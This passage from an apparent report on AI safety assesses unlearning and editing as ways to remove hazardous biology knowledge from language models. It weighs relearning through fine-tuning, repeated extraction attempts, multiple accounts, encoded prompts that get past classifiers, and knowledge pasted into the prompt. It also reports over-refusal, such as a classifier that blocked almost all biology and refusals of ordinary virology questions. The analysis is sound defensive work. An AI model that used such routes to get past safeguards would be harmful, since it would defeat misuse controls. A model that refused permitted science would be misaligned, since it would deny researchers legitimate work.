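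A defender of editing could reply that a procedure fails if a single step is missing. If an attack depends on 20 of the edited facts, and each edit holds independently with a probability of 95 per cent, the model will almost certainly not supply all 20. On average it will supply one. But an attacker may be able to find most of the others in textbooks. The edits therefore need to cover the facts that are hard to find elsewhere, and the developer may not know which those are. Counting facts also leaves out the skill of diagnosing and correcting mistakes, which is part of a capability.

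Unlearning handles this better because its effects can spread beyond the forget set. RMU lowered scores on questions too sensitive to publish as well as on those in the WMDP benchmark, and Li and colleagues concluded in 2024 that unlearning might be "a concrete path towards reducing malicious use". A forget set that covers only a sample of the subject may therefore be enough. But RMU also reduced scores on ordinary virology questions to the level of guessing. Unlearning has to remove dangerous facts that nobody listed without removing knowledge that doctors and researchers need.

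### The same facts in useful science

In some fields those two requirements conflict. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Producing a live vaccine likewise requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Harmful and harmless tasks share vocabulary, reasoning and weights, so training against one also degrades the other, an effect that *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) calls "concept bleeding".

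Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, measured the cost on several models. They tuned each method separately and reported the average of three runs. The table shows accuracy in per cent on WMDP biology, which should fall, and on a selection of MMLU subjects (biology, virology and subjects outside science), which should not:

| Method | Qwen2.5-14B, WMDP | Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B, WMDP | Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU |
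|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 79.2 | 79.7 | 71.8 | 71.9 |
| RMU | 22.9 | 72.7 | 37.0 | 51.6 |
| NPO | 44.8 | 50.3 | 54.7 | 62.6 |
| Refusal training | 1.9 | 47.9 | 5.8 | 42.4 |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 | 30.2 | 56.2 |

RMU's result on Qwen suggests that the damage to other knowledge can be moderate. RMU lowered Qwen's hazardous score to about chance and its average score on other subjects by only seven points. On Llama, however, the average fell by 20 points and the hazardous score stayed well above chance. The average across other subjects also obscures damage close to the removed subject. When Qwen had to write its own answers instead of choosing from four, it answered 34.3 per cent of ordinary virology questions correctly before RMU and 24.7 per cent afterwards.

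In their written answers, the unlearned models almost never refused a hazardous question, and usually gave a wrong answer instead. Lee, Han and Yun had three language models check whether the answers contained procedures, quantities or other practical detail, and counted an answer if at least one model flagged it. On 142 questions whose correct answers were of practical use, they counted 38.7 per cent of the answers after RMU and 39.4 per cent after NPO, compared with 88.7 per cent for the untreated model. The check did not require the detail to be right, so some of these answers might only have wasted an attacker's time.

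Lee, Han and Yun propose Token Inoculation, which works on nearly the opposite principle to unlearning. During further training, a special token marks the hazardous sentences, and the model learns to answer hazardous questions when the token is present and refuse them when it is absent. The company never gives the token to the public, so the model refuses the public's hazardous questions. Across 24 training runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively (correlation 0.54). If this holds more widely, removing the knowledge would make it harder for a model to tell which questions it should refuse. Barez and colleagues raise a similar concern about cybersecurity, where a model that no longer understands a type of vulnerability may fail to avoid it in the code it writes.

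Even Token Inoculation refused 30.1 per cent of the ordinary virology questions that required written answers. It also leaves the hazardous knowledge in the weights, which its inventors assume attackers cannot access.

One could object that the truly dangerous part of biology is small, and that the damage comes from targeting too much of the field. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for refusals, criticises the apparent choice between refusing whole areas of biology and letting dangerous information through. Anthropic's experience partly supports the objection. In June 2026 it released its model Claude Fable 5 with a classifier, a separate program that screens conversations, and set it to block almost all biology. When the classifier flags a conversation, a less capable model answers instead. In August, after rewriting the classifier's rules, Anthropic reported about 85 per cent fewer of these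 switches in its tests, so many of the original switches were evidently avoidable.

But questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development. Separating safe questions from dangerous ones would be harder by changing the weights. A company can revise a classifier without altering the model, and can relax it for a laboratory it has vetted, whereas everyone who uses an unlearned model gets the same weights. If only a narrow part of the science is dangerous, that is a better reason to control who can ask about that part than to remove it from the model.

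### How long recovery will remain a problem

The two previous sections gave evidence that current methods leave knowledge recoverable. Fourteen of 23 unlearned models still favoured the right answers to most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning, and a little further training reversed the effects of several standard methods.

This premise is the most likely to become outdated. In early 2025, Barez and colleagues wrote that methods designed to resist further training had major drawbacks in efficiency, stability and general performance. RepSelect and the combination of CIR and MCU have since made relearning much harder, with little loss of general knowledge at their recommended settings. Nobody has yet published a test of either against an attack with hundreds of millions of tokens, which filtered models have withstood. If one of them withstood such an attack, it would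 be reasonable to drop the premise for that method.

A method that made the listed facts permanently unrecoverable would not by itself refute the argument's other premises. It could still miss unlisted facts, damage the model's knowledge of related science, or leave the model able to learn the subject from a document in its prompt.

### One leak in three hundred tries

Suppose that an unlearned model gives away dangerous information once in every hundred attempts to extract it. If the attempts are independent,

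P(at least one leak in n tries) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each try independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the information, the chance of at least one leak is 63 per cent over 100 tries and 95 per cent over 300. A leak rate that looks very low in a test can therefore offer little protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

Many tests are needed to show that a model is unlikely to leak dangerous information to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If 300 tests produce no leaks, the leak rate is probably below 1 per cent, but at a rate of 1 per cent an attacker with 300 tries would probably succeed. To keep that attacker's chance of success below 5 per cent, the leak rate would have to be about 0.017 per cent or less. Establishing that with 95 per cent confidence would take about 17,500 tests without a leak, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack tested.

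OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a measure that accounts for repeated attempts. In one test, automated attackers try to talk the model into giving harmful help, adjusting their approach to its replies. For a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI ran this test without the classifiers that surround the model in normal use.

Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. A leak rate of 1 per cent might mean that 1 per cent of the facts leak every time and the rest never do. Someone who wanted one particular fact would then have a 1 per cent chance however often they tried, but someone satisfied with any of 300 facts would still have about a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one. Attackers also learn from failure. If the chance of success starts at 1 per cent and rises by a tenth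 of a percentage point with each attempt, an attacker has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding within 50 tries, compared with 39 per cent at a constant rate.

Monitoring changes the calculation more. Suppose the company that runs the model detects 5 per cent of attempts and closes the account each time. Then

P(leak before the account closes) = 0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17

With that account, the attacker's chance never exceeds 17 per cent, however long they keep trying, but with ten accounts it returns to 84 per cent. OpenAI tells businesses that build on its models that it may block users whose biology or chemistry requests look suspicious, and asks those businesses to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can also refuse a wider range of requests from people the company has flagged as potentially high risk, which should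 lower the leak rate for the people most likely to seek dangerous information.

One could object that this premise applies to every safeguard. No test can prove that a lock is unpickable, and people still use locks. One leak also does not amount to a weapon. An attacker who needs 20 separate answers, at an average of 100 tries each, has to make about 2,000 attempts. If the company detects 5 per cent of attempts, it can expect to detect about 100 of them, which is a substantial obstacle to misusing a monitored model. But someone running a downloaded copy has no account to lose, and may not need to extract the answers one at a time, because a single successful round of fine-tuning can restore many of them at once.

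### Knowledge from outside the weights

All the methods in this report try to control what a model knows from its weights, but a model can also use what it reads. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that this defeats even exact unlearning as a way of controlling what a model can do. Their name for the problem, "ununlearning", refers to the return of removed knowledge through the prompt. In symbols,

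M′(context + question) ≈ M(question)

where M is the original model and M′ is the model after unlearning.

Shumailov and colleagues illustrate the point with animals. Suppose a model defines a cat as something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger as a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra as something that is big, striped and gallops. A developer removes the concept of a tiger completely. The model still has "cat", "big" and "striped", since the last two are part of its definition of a zebra, so a user can still ask about a big, striped cat. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove "striped" as well, and the model would lose the concept of a zebra too. They make the same argument about bombs. A model that has lost the word may still contain enough chemistry to produce instructions for making a bomb from a description of one.

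The paper argues from examples like these and reports no experiments. A sceptic could also object that a user who can supply the missing knowledge already has it, so the model adds nothing. That is right for a single fact. Nobody can extract a stranger's home address from a model by typing the address into the prompt, and Shumailov and colleagues exclude privacy from their argument. Barez and colleagues consider removing personal data the most promising use of unlearning.

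The reply is weaker for a complex task, because a user may have the documents but lack the expertise to use them. Someone could paste in published papers they do not understand and rely on the model to combine them into a plan, adapt it to the available equipment and explain what went wrong. If the model can search the web, the user does not even need to find the papers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that users can get round both unlearning and data filtering by adding the relevant knowledge to the prompt.

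A model might also rebuild removed knowledge from what it still knows. Barez and colleagues suggest that it could reconstruct a security exploit from basic programming concepts, or find another way to make a chemical after forgetting the usual one. They present these as risks and do not measure how often they occur. The risk will probably grow as models reason better. Anthropic says that Fable 5 already outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and a model at that level probably needs fewer stored facts to reach a dangerous conclusion.

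Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a developer also has to filter the model's inputs and outputs, though they expect such filters to have limits because the danger of a request can depend on its context. Removing knowledge from the weights could still make filtering easier. If a user has to paste in papers on a pathogen, or the model has to search for them, the company running the model has more to detect than if the model already knew the answer, but this helps only if someone is monitoring the model's use.

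### Partial protection behind an interface

The premises support a warning against relying on unlearning alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the closest thing to an official assessment, is compatible with that warning. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote it with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. They say that unlearning can make models "substantially safer" while sacrificing some beneficial uses, but that it has so far been difficult to make robust. The report makes no policy recommendations.

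Unlearning is most useful when a company keeps the weights private. Users who can only send prompts cannot inspect, round or retrain the weights, so their main ways to recover the removed information are rewording questions, asking persistently and supplying knowledge in the prompt.

Unlearning might be particularly useful against people with little training, who may not notice when an answer is wrong. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology tasks and found that existing safeguards did not meaningfully hold them back. With access to language models, they often performed as well as experts or better. The study also found that refusing to answer was often less effective than giving plausible but false information. Unlearned models tend to give such false information, as the written answers in the study by Lee, Han and Yun showed.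 However, the novices were not using unlearned models, so the finding only hints that unlearning would slow them down. Confident wrong answers would also mislead students and doctors who asked about neighbouring subjects.

An imperfect method can be more useful when combined with others. Suppose the model leaks on 1 per cent of attempts, and a classifier blocks 95 per cent of the leaks before the user sees them. If the two fail independently, the leak rate is 0.05 per cent, and an attacker with 300 tries has a 14 per cent chance of success instead of 95. But if every trick that works on the model also works on the classifier, for example because the attacker writes in code, the chance is still 95 per cent. Combining methods therefore helps most when they fail for different reasons. The position paper *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) recommends combining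 controls on training data, on the model itself and on the system around it, because each has characteristic weaknesses when used alone.

Barez and colleagues warn that combining several safety methods can compound the loss of performance. Adding unlearning to refusal training might also make the refusals less selective, if Lee, Han and Yun are right that a model refuses more precisely when it knows more about the subject.

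### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model loses most of these layers on release. Anyone who downloads it can leave out the classifiers, and the developer cannot monitor requests or close accounts. Bengio and colleagues emphasise that release is also irreversible, since nobody can recall the copies or force their owners to install a correction. By contrast, a company that discovers a new attack on a hosted model can change the model the same day.

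Unlearning appeals to developers of open models because it stays with the weights when other safeguards do not. But it has to withstand everything an attacker can do to those weights, for as long as copies exist. It might still hinder the many people who lack the skill or motivation to undo it. There is much better evidence for filtering the training data as a defence against capable attackers. Bengio and colleagues describe filtering as ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training. However, a filtered open model can still use dangerous material supplied in its prompt, and nobody can monitor for that.

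Developers of open models can also avoid depending on the safeguard by testing how dangerous a model would be if its safeguards failed. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it fine-tuned them as an attacker might and reported that even these versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. This approach works only for models too weak to do serious harm, and open models are improving quickly. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that open models trail closed ones by six to twelve months. An ability that a company restricts with classifiers may therefore appear in a downloadable model about a year later.

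Private weights can also become public. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they note that the data centres holding them may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A company that relies on its interface to protect an unlearned model therefore also depends on keeping the weights from being stolen.

### What developers rely on

The leading developers mostly leave dual-use knowledge in their models and control access to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the two as configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional protections in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic says the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also shared an underlying model. If the company had removed the knowledge from the shared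 weights, it could not sell that knowledge to some customers while withholding it from others.

OpenAI's approach is similar. To protect against cyberattacks, it combines refusal training, classifiers, later analysis of how people used its models, and action against those who misuse them. Its measures for biology also include training on dual-use requests, monitoring and enforcement. In a summary of GPT-6 Astra's training data for European regulators, OpenAI says it filtered the text "for quality and safety", a phrase too general to show whether it removed hazardous biology.

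Neither company lists unlearning or editing among these safeguards, and no leading developer appears to have reported using either to remove hazardous knowledge from a released model. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include both companies, classes unlearning as exploratory. It says that developers rely more on measures applied after release, which they can implement and assess more reliably. It also says that relatively modest fine-tuning may reverse unlearning. Anthropic gave a similar reason for experimenting with filtering, saying that existing unlearning methods can struggle to remove harmful content without impairing other abilities.

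This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because companies do not publish everything they do in training, and they have commercial reasons to keep a capability that vetted customers will pay for. Their preference for classifiers does not show that classifiers are secure. In its work on removable modules, Anthropic says that classifiers and refusal training are hard to make robust without worsening performance on harmless requests, and much the same trade-off has limited unlearning.
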